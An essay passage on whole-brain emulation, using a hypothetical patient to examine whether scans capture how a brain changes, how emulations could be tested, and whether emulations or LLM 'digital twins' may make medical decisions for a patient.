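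By this standard, Ruth's family would probably accept a fixed emulation. It would repeat itself and forget their visits, as someone with Alzheimer's disease might, but it would be as kind and honest as Ruth was on Monday. They might be quicker to reject a constant-chemistry emulation, even one with an excellent memory. If the wrong level of serotonin or dopamine made it indifferent to their feelings or willing to lie to them about money, it would have the changes that mattered most to the relatives in the survey.

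These results call for caution. The researchers found participants through online support groups, which people may be more likely to join when they are struggling. All the information came from the relatives, so someone who felt that she had lost her husband might also have remembered his behaviour as worse than it was. The patients also had not been assigned to diseases at random, as people in a drug trial are to treatments.

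Starmans and Bloom (2018) raise a more basic objection in *Nothing Personal*. When a woman says that her husband is a different person since his illness, she usually means that he has changed a great deal, not that somebody else has taken his place. She still visits him, signs forms as his wife and expects the bank to treat his account as his. She is denying that he is similar to his old self, but he can still be what philosophers call numerically the same man. When people are asked whether a patient seems like a stranger, it is hard to tell from their answers whether they are judging similarity or numerical identity.

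People's judgments of identity also seem to depend on whether a change is for the better or for the worse. In *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015), Tobia told some people about a kind man who became cruel after an accident, and others about a cruel man who became kind. Although the change was equally large in both stories, people were more inclined to say that the first man was no longer the same person. It is hard to see why a person should survive becoming better but not becoming worse, so people were probably expressing disapproval or loss as well as a belief about who had survived.

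A relative's judgement is therefore evidence about how people will treat someone, which can have serious consequences. If Ruth's sister sees the emulation as Ruth, she may confide in it, ask its advice about the operation and feel that switching it off would be a betrayal. If she does not, she may ignore an accurate prediction. Families' feelings about who a patient is now also affect the dispute over whether a person with dementia should be bound by instructions she wrote years before. But the sister could be wrong about the emulation. She might accept a good imitation that runs on the wrong machinery, or reject a faithful copy because it told her something unkind that Ruth had always thought.

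## Whether a brain scan can capture how that brain would change

A scan of Ruth's brain would show the state of her synapses, but it might not show how they were going to change. Someone who thinks that memories, character and values make her who she is could accept such a scan and let engineers use textbook rules for how synapses change. The emulation will probably need Ruth's own rules to satisfy someone who thinks a person is something that develops, because with different rules it would start as Ruth but develop as somebody else.

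In the three-part model, the rules at issue are G, which updates the lasting settings, and H, which updates the chemistry. Each has a general form and some numbers to fill in. In the example of the stretch and the heat pad, the learning rule might have the same form in everybody, but the learning rate, which is 0.1 for Ruth, might vary from person to person.

A single scan may not reveal the learning rate. Suppose Ruth expected nothing from the stretch at first, and it gave her 0.8 every time she tried it. At a rate of 0.1, she would expect about 0.6 after 13 attempts, and at a rate of 0.05, after 27. The synapses that store this expectation could look identical in both cases. But if the stretch stopped working, the slower learner would take twice as many attempts to give it up. A second scan a week later would help to tell the two cases apart, but that is impossible if the first scan destroys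 the brain. Still, the rate must have some physical basis, so a single scan that recorded the right molecules might reveal it indirectly.

### What general biology could supply

Much of the information an emulation needs is the same in everyone. For example, a given type of ion channel opens and closes in about the same way in Ruth's neurons as in her surgeon's. Neuroscientists could work out such facts once, from other brains, and use them in every emulation.

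The genome also varies from person to person. Linssen and Koene give the example of COMT, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine at the front of the brain. A common variant is associated with better working memory, and a saliva sample would easily show which variant Ruth has. But studies of more than 200,000 people have linked hundreds of places in the genome to intelligence scores, each with a tiny effect, so checking a few genes is unlikely to reveal much about how she learns.

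Gene expression, meaning which genes a cell is using, is harder to measure because it differs between cells and changes with their activity. The density of receptors, the molecules that detect transmitters and neuromodulators, can differ from one synapse to the next. Electron microscopy, the usual scanning method, shows the shapes of cells very well but reveals little about their receptors or ion channels, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can make out synapses, might do better because it can preserve labels that identify particular molecules.

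Engineers can sometimes infer missing numbers from what a circuit does. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. Its builders knew the wiring but not the strength of each connection, so they estimated the strengths by training the model to detect motion. The trained model reproduced known features of the real system, such as cells that respond to movement in one direction. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the neuroscientist Ila Fiete calls results like this promising but says the challenge is to do the same for a whole brain, when nobody knows what most of its circuits do.

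The fly modellers had a clear target because they knew what correct motion detection looks like. To infer how Ruth's synapses change, engineers would need a record of Ruth changing as their target. The fly model also used one set of numbers for each type of cell. That may be enough for vision, which works much the same way in all flies, but it would miss differences between two people with the same types of cell.

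### What present models leave out

The checklist that Zanichelli and colleagues propose for a "minimal brain emulation" requires full dynamic plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections, and several neuromodulator systems that interact and feed back on one another. A fixed emulation fails the plasticity requirement, although it would get a little credit on their scale for the short-term synaptic changes it keeps. A constant-chemistry emulation fails the neuromodulator requirement.

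However, the checklist does not require the plasticity to be the original person's. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate question, to be settled by comparing a model's predictions with a biological reference. An approximate emulation of Ruth could therefore meet every requirement while growing and pruning her connections by rules averaged over a thousand other people. Similarly, an emulation that learned for years would reach the top of their scale of learning horizons even if it drew different lessons from those years than Ruth would have.

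No current model comes close to meeting the checklist's standard for chemistry, even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. The worm's genome codes for more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that often act as neuromodulators. Researchers have matched neuropeptides to receptors in 461 pairings, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that no simulation of the worm includes any of these pairings.

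This omission probably matters. In one experiment, researchers stimulated the worm's neurons with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring diagram, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted by the McGovern Institute, argues that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to emulate a brain, because scientists have had the worm's diagram for decades and still cannot emulate its brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. He may well be right, but scientists might instead have had enough information about the worm's wiring and lacked the general knowledge of biology needed to interpret it.

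Recordings of brain activity could supply some of the missing rules, but researchers usually have to pool them across individuals. One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could then predict a worm's brain activity about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting nine times as far ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Pooling is reasonable for worms because they are so alike, although 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ even between worms of the same age and sex. A rule learned from 8,400 people would describe an average person, and Ruth may learn differently.

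Data on lasting change are even scarcer. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial dataset on plasticity in young zebrafish, which are among the easiest vertebrates to study because their brains are transparent.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Philip Shiu and colleagues' 2024 fly model, the one behind Eon's video, shows how much a model can do without any lasting change. It contains more than 127,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is:

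w(i, j) = W × s(i, j) × n(i, j)

Here n is the number of synapses between the two neurons in the scanned brain, and s is +1 if the first neuron excites the second and −1 if it inhibits it. W is the same for every connection. The modellers chose W so that when they made the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a neuron that helps to extend the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. Nothing in the formula varies with time, so the synapses do not change however long the model runs. In the model, neurons that release dopamine or serotonin excite the neurons they connect to, as most other neurons do, and do not affect learning.

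The model still did well. Shiu and colleagues compared its predictions with feeding and grooming experiments in which they recorded neurons in real flies, silenced them, or switched them on with light. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91% of 164 predictions were correct.

That figure may be the source of the 91% behavioural accuracy that Eon's chief executive claimed for the company's virtual fly. If so, it does not show how often the virtual fly in the video walked or groomed itself correctly, because Shiu and colleagues' 2024 work tested predictions about neurons in a model that had no body.

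The 164 predictions also provide little evidence about individuals. The fly that supplied the wiring diagram was dead, so the researchers had to test the predictions on other flies. The model's success therefore depends on what flies have in common, such as extending their mouthparts towards sugar. Genetically identical flies can differ for days in whether they prefer to turn left or right, and a model of one particular fly should reproduce that fly's preference, as well as its avoidance of any smell it had learned to avoid. Feeding and grooming are mostly innate, so a model with constant synapses can reproduce them well, but Ruth's decision about surgery depends much more on what she has learned.

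### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain contains

Many neuroscientists think that a brain's structure holds its long-term memories, but they disagree about how much anyone could recover from it. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024 for *What are memories made of?*. They emailed researchers who had published on engrams (the physical traces of memories) and people who had presented at a large computational neuroscience conference. Only 12.1% of the engram researchers (33 people) and 7.3% of the conference group (279 people) responded, and about a quarter of those who started the survey did not finish. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for brain emulation were less likely to be especially keen to reply.

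Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". Fewer (45.6%) agreed that a perfect snapshot of a brain, down to its individual molecules, would in theory allow someone to read out at least one specific memory, and 32.1% disagreed.

Respondents then considered aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes brain tissue chemically and then cools it to a glassy state. They estimated the chance that a brain preserved this way would keep enough information for someone to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but few people seem to have answered close to that, since the answers peaked near 10% and 75%. The engram researchers had a lower median than the conference group (30% against 50%), but there were so few engram researchers that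 the difference could easily be chance.

The questions about emulation bear more directly on Ruth. In one scenario, scientists have a detailed structural map of an animal's brain but recordings of activity only from other members of its species. This is close to filling in the rules from general biology. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that someone could in theory build a successful emulation was 40%. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues added recordings from the animal itself, the median rose to 62%. The typical respondent therefore seems to think that a living brain's activity reveals something important about the individual that a structural map might miss.

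Both questions were about reproducing the "long-term memory behavior of the original brain", so neither figure is an estimate of whether the emulation would go on to change as the original would have. A fixed emulation that recalled everything Ruth knew on Monday might count as a success. Elsewhere, the survey defined an emulation more strictly, requiring its behaviour to be indistinguishable from the original's. Some respondents commented that the term was ambiguous, so they may not all have been estimating the same thing.

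The 70.5% figure also doesn't show whether a scan can capture how a brain would change. Someone could think that synaptic strengths store Ruth's memory of her last holiday and that molecular details determine how quickly those strengths change. On that view, a scan of the synapses alone would capture what Ruth knows but not how she learns.

### Mandelbaum's objection to wiring diagrams

The philosopher Mandelbaum (2022) argues in *Everything and More* that a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, would leave out much of a person's present psychology, as well as her future. It omits serotonin, dopamine and hormones, which can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts or silence a whole circuit. In the worm, they act on every neuron and synapse. He also quotes two supporters of connectome research who accept that drugs can bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations, probably without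 altering the connectome. Two people could therefore have the same wiring but be in very different states of mind.

Mandelbaum thinks this matters for identity because people often see being calm or energetic as central to who they are. He asks whether a copy of your connectome would be you if it were "a sickly sloth" and you were full of energy. He also doubts that an upload without the right feelings would want anything. If it wanted nothing, it would have no reason to act, however much it knew. Such an emulation might recite both surgeons' figures for Ruth's operation without preferring either outcome.

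An emulation can include more than wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom already thought that modelling neuromodulators was probably crucial. In *Structural brain preservation*, McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) say that preservation needs to keep a "biomolecule-annotated connectome", which records receptors, ion channels and other molecules as well as connections. They argue that this record need not be perfect, because molecules in the brain occur in groups whose levels rise and fall together, so scientists could estimate the levels of decayed molecules from those that remain. Several of the researchers work for organisations that promote or provide brain preservation, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such methods keep the information needed to preserve a person.

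Mandelbaum anticipates a version of this reply. Functionalists, who think a mental state is defined by what it does, can say that parts smaller than neurons perform the relevant functions. Mandelbaum accepts that this is probably the best answer available, but he thinks it removes much of the appeal of emulation, which was that engineers could copy a brain without understanding or recording everything in it. If they had to copy every molecule, the project would be hopeless for the foreseeable future.

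His evidence shows that chemistry matters, but not that every molecule does. Ruth's exact dopamine level at the moment of the scan is probably unimportant, since it would have changed within minutes. Her emulation mainly needs to reproduce how her dopamine responds to events, which depends on more stable features, such as how many dopamine neurons she has and where her receptors are. A scan that recorded molecules could show both. The reply therefore answers the claim that emulation must leave out a person's moods, but it does not help an emulation built from a wiring diagram, which is the kind of map scientists can make now.

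Even a perfect brain scan would not fully capture how hormones would change the brain, because many hormones come from elsewhere in the body. When the second surgeon frightens Ruth, her brain signals her adrenal glands, and how much cortisol they release depends partly on the glands themselves. In the three-part model, some of H is outside her head. Doctors could measure her hormones over several ordinary and stressful days, which would be far easier than mapping her synapses, but they would have to know to do this before the scan.

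### Which tests would expose a fixed emulation

If a scan can't be relied on to capture Ruth's rules of change, someone needs to test whether her emulation has them. Linssen and Koene propose testing both the network and behaviour. The network tests would compare how often neurons fire, how closely their firing is correlated, whether they repeat particular patterns and how they respond to stimuli. The behavioural tests would include standard psychological tests and personal ones, such as questions about events that only the original would remember. The emulation should match the original's results even where they are poor, so if Ruth were dyslexic, her emulation should be too.

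Linssen and Koene do not discuss fixed emulations, but one should pass any test of what Ruth knew or could do on Monday, including vocabulary, typing, memories of her childhood and rotating shapes in her mind. It should also manage the Stroop test, in which people see the word "red" printed in green and have to name the colour of the ink. It would probably pass several memory tests too, such as the N-back task, in which people watch a series of letters and respond when one matches the letter a certain number of steps earlier. The emulation's ongoing activity could hold a few letters for a few seconds, as Ruth's would.

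The emulation would fail once the test lasted longer than that activity. One proposed test is to copy a complicated figure from memory. If the emulation drew the figure immediately, it might do as well as Ruth. If the tester first talked to it about something else for half an hour, it might not remember having seen a figure. Asking it to retell a story the next morning would reveal the same problem.

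Repeating almost any test would also expose a fixed emulation, because practice would improve Ruth's score but not the emulation's. Linssen and Koene say that a reliable test should give consistent results whenever somebody takes it. By that standard the emulation would be an ideal subject, and tests scored for consistency could rate it highly because of its failure to learn. A tester who expected Ruth to get better at mazes with practice would notice that the emulation had not.

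The network tests, too, might show nothing unusual if they were run only once, on the first morning, because a fixed emulation's neurons can fire at the right rates and in the right patterns. To find the fault, the tester could play a tone before each of a series of mild shocks, then play the tone alone the next day. A brain that had learned the connection would respond to the tone differently from before.

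A reset emulation would pass all of these tests if they fell between two resets. An approximate emulation is harder to detect, because it does improve with practice and the tester has to find out whether it improves as Ruth does. Suppose the tester counts how many attempts each of them takes to abandon a treatment that has stopped working. Ruth takes three on average and the emulation takes six, both with a standard deviation of 3 across tasks. With about eight tasks each, the difference would be twice its standard error. If the averages differed by only 0.3 of an attempt, reaching that threshold would take about 800 tasks each. An error that small would hardly matter by Friday, but errors in a learning rule can build up over the years.

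All these comparisons require a record of how Ruth learns. While she is alive and awake, the tester can give her the same tasks as the emulation. If the scan will destroy her brain, somebody has to record her learning beforehand, and the tasks should be new to her, because an emulation that remembered the answers would not need to learn them.

No test before Friday could show whether the emulation would still change as Ruth does thirty years from now. A fast computer might run the emulation through those years in a month, but the tester would have to wait thirty years for Ruth. The emulation would also need the same experiences as her, and nobody could know within that month what hers would be.

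## Whether an emulation may decide on a person's behalf

Suppose Ruth collapses on Thursday before deciding whether to have the operation, and the surgeons need an answer by Friday. Her emulation has heard both surgeons' figures and says it would go ahead. Her husband thinks she would refuse. If the emulation is the better judge of what she would choose, perhaps the hospital should follow its advice.

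Bioethicists already disagree about whether much simpler predictors may decide for a patient. According to *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), Hubbard and Greenblum argue that a computer program should replace the family as decision-maker if it is more accurate and less biased. Earp and colleagues would have the program advise relatives, who would still make the decision. The two sides could agree about how accurate a program was and still disagree about whether accuracy gives it the right to decide.

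### What consent requires

While Ruth is awake, nobody gains the authority to decide for her by predicting what she would choose. A surgeon who was 99% sure that she would agree to the operation would still have to ask, and operating without asking would wrong her even if he was right. Her consent is valid if she has the relevant information, nobody is forcing her, and she has decision-making capacity, meaning she is able to make this particular decision. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, capacity depends on whether someone can understand the information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice, though a person who can retain it only briefly may still be able to decide.

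A fixed emulation might have all the abilities on that list, at least for a choice it can make in one sitting. But its capacity would allow it to consent only for itself. If Ruth had an identical twin who reasoned exactly as she does, that similarity would not entitle the twin to consent to surgery on Ruth's spine. Parfit's followers, who might say it hardly matters whether the emulation is Ruth, would still have to explain why being so close to her gives it control over her body.

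Once Ruth is unconscious, somebody else has to decide, and in many countries the guiding rule is substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides the rule into a question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. The emulation can help answer the question. If the moral claim is right, her husband and doctors should follow her wishes, but it doesn't settle who should work out what those wishes are.

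It also matters what the emulation is predicting. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) respond to a critic, Schwan, who asked whether a predictor should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits the patient's values. They prefer the choice that fits the patient's values. Someone terrified of needles might refuse a drug he needs, and they do not want a predictor to repeat that refusal once he is unconscious.

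A faithful emulation would copy Ruth's terror, so its answer could predict hers very well and still be a bad substituted judgement. A constant-chemistry emulation that could not panic might do better here, but only by luck, because the same missing chemistry could also remove a fear that Ruth would stand by.

### An advance directive that can answer questions

An advance directive is an instruction that someone gives while she has decision-making capacity, for use if she loses it. Few people write one, and those that exist often don't cover what happens. Earp and colleagues begin their 2024 proposal with a 26-year-old woman who had a cardiac arrest and was in a persistent vegetative state six months later. She had left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A fixed emulation of her would have been like a directive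 dated on the day of the scan, except that the doctors could have asked it about tube feeding.

But when Ruth signs a directive refusing surgery, she is exercising her own authority over her body. If the emulation says on Friday that it would refuse, Ruth has not refused anything. On Monday, she could have signed a form naming the emulation as her representative, as people name a husband or a friend. *Surrogate Decision Making* traces the power to decide for someone else to agency, an idea from English common law in which one person acts for another. On this model, the emulation's authority would come from Ruth's signature, and its accuracy would only be her reason for choosing it.

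An emulation's instructions are hardest to justify when the patient is awake and seems to want something else. Suppose Ruth has dementia decades after the scan. She no longer recognises her sister, but she enjoys her meals and the radio. She catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. The emulation remembers how much Ruth dreaded dementia and says she would not want treatment.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses a similar case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student had described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease, as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin supposes that Margo, while she was well, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He thinks doctors should respect it. He argues that people have "experiential" interests in enjoying themselves and avoiding pain, and "critical"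 interests in living the kind of life they think is good. Margo can still enjoy a sandwich, but she can no longer judge what would make her life as a whole good, so Dworkin thinks her earlier decision still applies.

On this view, Ruth's emulation would be valuable because it could explain how she hoped her life would end. But Dworkin's argument supports following the last decision she made while competent, and the emulation can report only what she thought on the day of the scan. Ten years after the scan, she might have watched her mother live contentedly with dementia and become much less afraid of it. If Ruth changes her mind, she can tear up a directive, but the fixed emulation will keep giving the old answer. Before relying on the emulation, the hospital would need to know that she had not changed her mind since the scan, which the emulation cannot tell them.

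In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replies that Dworkin gives too little weight to the woman as she is now. People who write directives often know little about the illness and cannot foresee how they will adapt to it, and nobody checks that they are as well informed as a patient about to have surgery. Dresser also takes seriously Parfit's idea that if dementia destroys enough psychological connections, the patient may not be the same person who signed the directive. She would have doctors protect the patient's current interests, so a contented woman with a treatable infection should usually get antibiotics.

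The emulation would meet part of Dresser's complaint, because doctors could tell it about the latest research on dementia and check that it had understood. Experience would be harder to give it. An emulation that learned could spend a month visiting Ruth and might come to think her life was better than it had expected. A fixed emulation would feel Monday's dread at every visit and be shocked to see her each time. Dresser's main point would hold even against a perfect emulation, since Ruth's enjoyment of the radio does not depend on what anybody remembers about her earlier opinions.

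The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) that many patients with Alzheimer's can still value things as well as feel pleasure and pain, though they may be unable to plan or to tell the story of their lives. Valuing something is more than wanting it. A man who values helping with research thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and he feels proud when he does it well. Jaworska thinks carers should respect such values and supply the planning the patient can't manage. If Ruth still cares about being there when her grandchildren visit, that is a reason to treat her pneumonia, whatever she wanted thirty years earlier.

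On Jaworska's view, the emulation would have a smaller role. It could advise carers on how to serve a value Ruth still has, for example by suggesting songs the grandchildren might sing with her, but it should not overrule her. Even an emulation made long ago could give useful advice if her tastes had not changed.

These three positions differ little on the Friday after the scan. Ruth is unconscious, so she has no present wishes that her opinions from Monday could override, and the scan captured her values only four days ago. The positions diverge when a patient is awake and has changed, which is also when a fixed emulation is least reliable.

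### A patient whose capacity depended on a switch

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Surgeons had implanted electrodes deep in his brain three years earlier. The stimulation helped him move, but it also made him manic, with chaotic behaviour, grandiose ideas and serious debts. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulator, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No setting in between gave him both his judgement and his mobility.

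The patient could live in a nursing home with the stimulation off, clear-headed but bedridden, or on a psychiatric ward with it on, manic but able to move and look after himself. The doctors considered him competent to make this decision while the stimulation was off, and in that state he chose stimulation and the ward. He was then legally committed to a psychiatric hospital at his own request.

His doctors followed the sensible rule of asking him while he had capacity. His answer was in effect an advance directive that applied once somebody turned a switch. Dworkin could approve of this, but Dresser would presumably want to know how the man felt about the ward once he was living there.

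The rule does not resolve cases in which a patient has capacity in both states. Ruth's emulation might accept the operation at one level of serotonin and refuse it at another, while reasoning well at both. Citalopram similarly changed what volunteers would pay to avoid a shock. Programmers who wanted the emulation to say yes could try different settings until it did. To prevent this, someone with no stake in the answer would have to choose the settings before anyone asked the question, ideally from measurements of Ruth's own chemistry on ordinary days.

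Even the man's competent state was not neutral, because he chose while he was stuck in bed, which could have made movement seem worth almost any harm. He had an advantage over a fixed emulation, because he had lived in both states and presumably remembered something of each. If programmers raised a fixed emulation's dopamine for a day and then lowered it, the emulation would have no lasting memory of the higher level, so it could not compare the two from experience.

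### How well relatives predict

Relatives are not very good at substituted judgement. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, and the surrogates tried to guess their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them, or if the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

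An emulation of Ruth would not have to be perfect to improve on this. But imaginary situations are only a substitute for real ones, and nobody can check a prediction against the wishes of a patient who never wakes up. Even if a patient does recover, the illness may have changed her mind, as Earp and colleagues note in their 2026 paper.

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative in 2014, although *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea back to 2007. Their "patient preference predictor" would use a survey of many people's treatment preferences to find patterns by age, sex, religion and other traits, then predict an unconscious patient's wishes from those of similar people. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* gives a common objection, that such decisions should reflect the patient's own values and not correlations in the population.

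Earp and colleagues designed their personalised version, the P4, to answer this objection. They would further train a large language model on a patient's emails, medical records, questionnaires or past treatment decisions to create what they call a "digital psychological twin". They had not built one when they published the idea in 2024, and in 2026 they were still working on a detailed prototype.

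Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built something similar with other methods. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, one on the kind of data found in health records, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners. The best accuracy was 70.6%, not much higher than the 68% in the older review, although the two figures come from different questions.

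### What digital twins can do

Researchers have also tested language models that imitate particular people on a wide range of questions. Like the P4, these "digital twins" are simulations rather than emulations because they contain no model of anyone's neurons. Their results are a useful guide to how well a person can be imitated without copying their brain, but they are not evidence about how well a copied brain would do.

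*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known early result. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The model's answers matched theirs 85% as accurately as their own second answers matched their first.

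*Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that Park's 85% is measured relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, and is not a raw rate of agreement. If someone repeats 80% of her answers after two weeks and the model matches 68% of them, the model scores 85% (0.68 / 0.80). Earp and colleagues (2026) suggest that a P4 with something like 85% accuracy would be much better than most human surrogates. But the 68% for human surrogates is a raw rate of agreement. If patients also repeated only 80% of their answers, the surrogates would score 85% on Park's scale too. The 80% is an assumption, but the comparison is not fair until someone measures both on the same scale.

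Later tests have made it less clear how well these twins predict individuals' answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 people had each answered more than 500 questions. An earlier test on that dataset had found the twins about 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies and compared 164 of their responses with their twins' responses.

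They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale of 1 to 7, a 6 instead of a 5 scores 0.833. The average results were:

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

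Most of the accuracy therefore came from knowing how people in general answer. The correlation measures how well the twins predicted which people would give higher answers than others. It was 0.197, so the twins accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people (0.197²). Ruth's husband needs to know whether Ruth is an exception, which the twins were poor at predicting. He can know what most patients would choose without a program.

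Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got better results using answers from a long-running German household survey. Their best twins reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.590 for 500 people. One likely reason is that their test questions came from the same survey as the answers they gave the model, while Peng and colleagues ran new studies. Ruth's choice about her spine is more like a new study, unless she has already made several similar choices.

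A sample of a person's decisions may help predict their choices more than a longer biography would. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), giving language models 20 of a person's decisions about kidney patients hardly improved their predictions of the rest. But a small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions got about 82% right when there was no option to be undecided. The decisions evidently contained enough information about the person, but the language models failed to use it. If Ruth wanted somebody to be able to predict her medical choices, it might help if she spent an hour deciding hypothetical cases.

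A good score on such tests does not tell a researcher when to stop asking the real person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) makes this point about surveys, where a twin can predict held-out answers well even though researchers don't know how many human participants it could replace. The accuracy a hospital should require depends on how much harm a mistake would do, just as the level of agreement Ruth needs before cooperating with a copy depends on the prizes.

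Anyone can also update a simulation, which gives it one advantage over a fixed emulation. Earp and colleagues point out that a P4 could include data from the weeks just before a patient lost capacity. Twenty years after the scan, a program given Ruth's recent emails might predict her choices better than a detailed copy of her brain as it was then.

### Whether the better predictor should decide

Suppose emulations correctly predict what 80 in every 100 patients would choose, and relatives correctly predict 68. Following the emulations would then give 12 more patients in every 100 the treatment they would have chosen. That is a strong reason to listen to emulations. Differences like this give Hubbard and Greenblum's argument most of its force.

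Patients may care who decides for them as well as what is decided. Ruth might prefer her husband to make the choice even if he is more likely to get it wrong, and a rule that respects her wishes should respect that preference too. Earp and colleagues report that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often do not know what patients want. This suggests that many people would accept help from a good predictor, though accepting a program's advice is a smaller step than letting a copy of yourself make the decision.

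Some critics of preference predictors say that a machine cannot respect a patient's autonomy because it does not appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody holds relatives to this standard. A husband can correctly report what his wife told him last week without understanding why she thought it. The objection is even weaker against a conscious emulation, because it would have the reasons the patient had when she was scanned and would find them compelling.

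A fixed emulation would be much worse at answering for its decision afterwards. If Ruth woke up paralysed and asked in December why it had agreed to the operation, it would not remember having agreed. It could only read the notes and guess. Her husband could tell her what he had been thinking, and she could be angry with him. Unless Ruth has appointed the emulation herself, the hospital should probably give its answer a lot of weight but leave the decision with someone who can explain it later.

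### Debts, promises and the law

A representative often has to make commitments for someone, which raises the question of whether Ruth's existing commitments also belong to her emulation. *When the brain leaves the body, does identity move with it?* (Hamm, 2023) describes a study of a similar question about brain transplants by the psychologist John Protzko and his colleagues. In their stories, people with debts died suddenly and surgeons moved their brains into new bodies. About a third of participants thought the debts stayed with the body, and about as many thought they followed the mind. The rest divided them between the two. Accountants, lawyers and bankers were more likely than other people to leave the debts with the body, although Protzko thought they should have been inclined to say that debts follow the brain.

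Someone who thinks a debt stays behind when a whole living brain moves to another body would presumably not transfer the debt to software. The case for transferring it is also weaker when the original is still alive. If Ruth owes the bank £10,000 and each of ten emulations also owes £10,000, the bank is owed an extra £100,000 just because she was scanned. Dividing the debt equally would avoid this, but then Ruth could shed most of her debt by being copied. It is much simpler to say that Ruth alone still owes all of it.

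A promise does not always bind only the original person. If Ruth promised a friend on Sunday to keep a secret, her emulation knows the secret too, and the friend would surely expect it to keep quiet. This duty seems to apply to every copy that remembers the secret.

A fixed emulation will forget any new promise it makes. People are still bound by promises they have forgotten, but it would be foolish to rely on a promise from someone who is certain to forget it, unless somebody else keeps a record. If the emulation promises the surgeon that Ruth will attend his follow-up study, she has no obligation to go unless she authorized it to make promises on her behalf.

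No court has ruled on whether a human emulation can consent, borrow money or represent a patient, because nobody has made one. No legislature appears to have written rules for emulations. The nearest existing law gives little support for letting them do these things. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising artificial intelligence as a legal person, but it is unclear whether a court would apply them to an emulation.

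If Ruth named her emulation as her representative today, the form would probably have no legal effect. She could come close to what she wants by naming her husband instead and asking him in writing to follow the emulation's advice.

### When the emulation has interests of its own

A conscious emulation may be harmed by what its makers do to keep it useful. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation built from scans of thousands of people. Her makers erase her memory when she makes choices they dislike, and they often return her to earlier states in which she worked better. She is most productive at office tasks when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday. Bradley and Saad argue that treating a human this way would be grossly wrong, and that treating Emma this way is plausibly wrong too.

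A well-meaning hospital could treat Ruth's emulation similarly. To find out how likely Ruth is to accept the operation, the doctors might restore Monday's state and ask the question repeatedly. If the true chance is 60%, 25 runs would give an estimate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and 100 runs would halve that error. But at the start of each run, the doctors would have to tell someone who feels that she is Ruth that Ruth is unconscious and may die. They would have to decide how many times it was acceptable to do that to get a more precise estimate.

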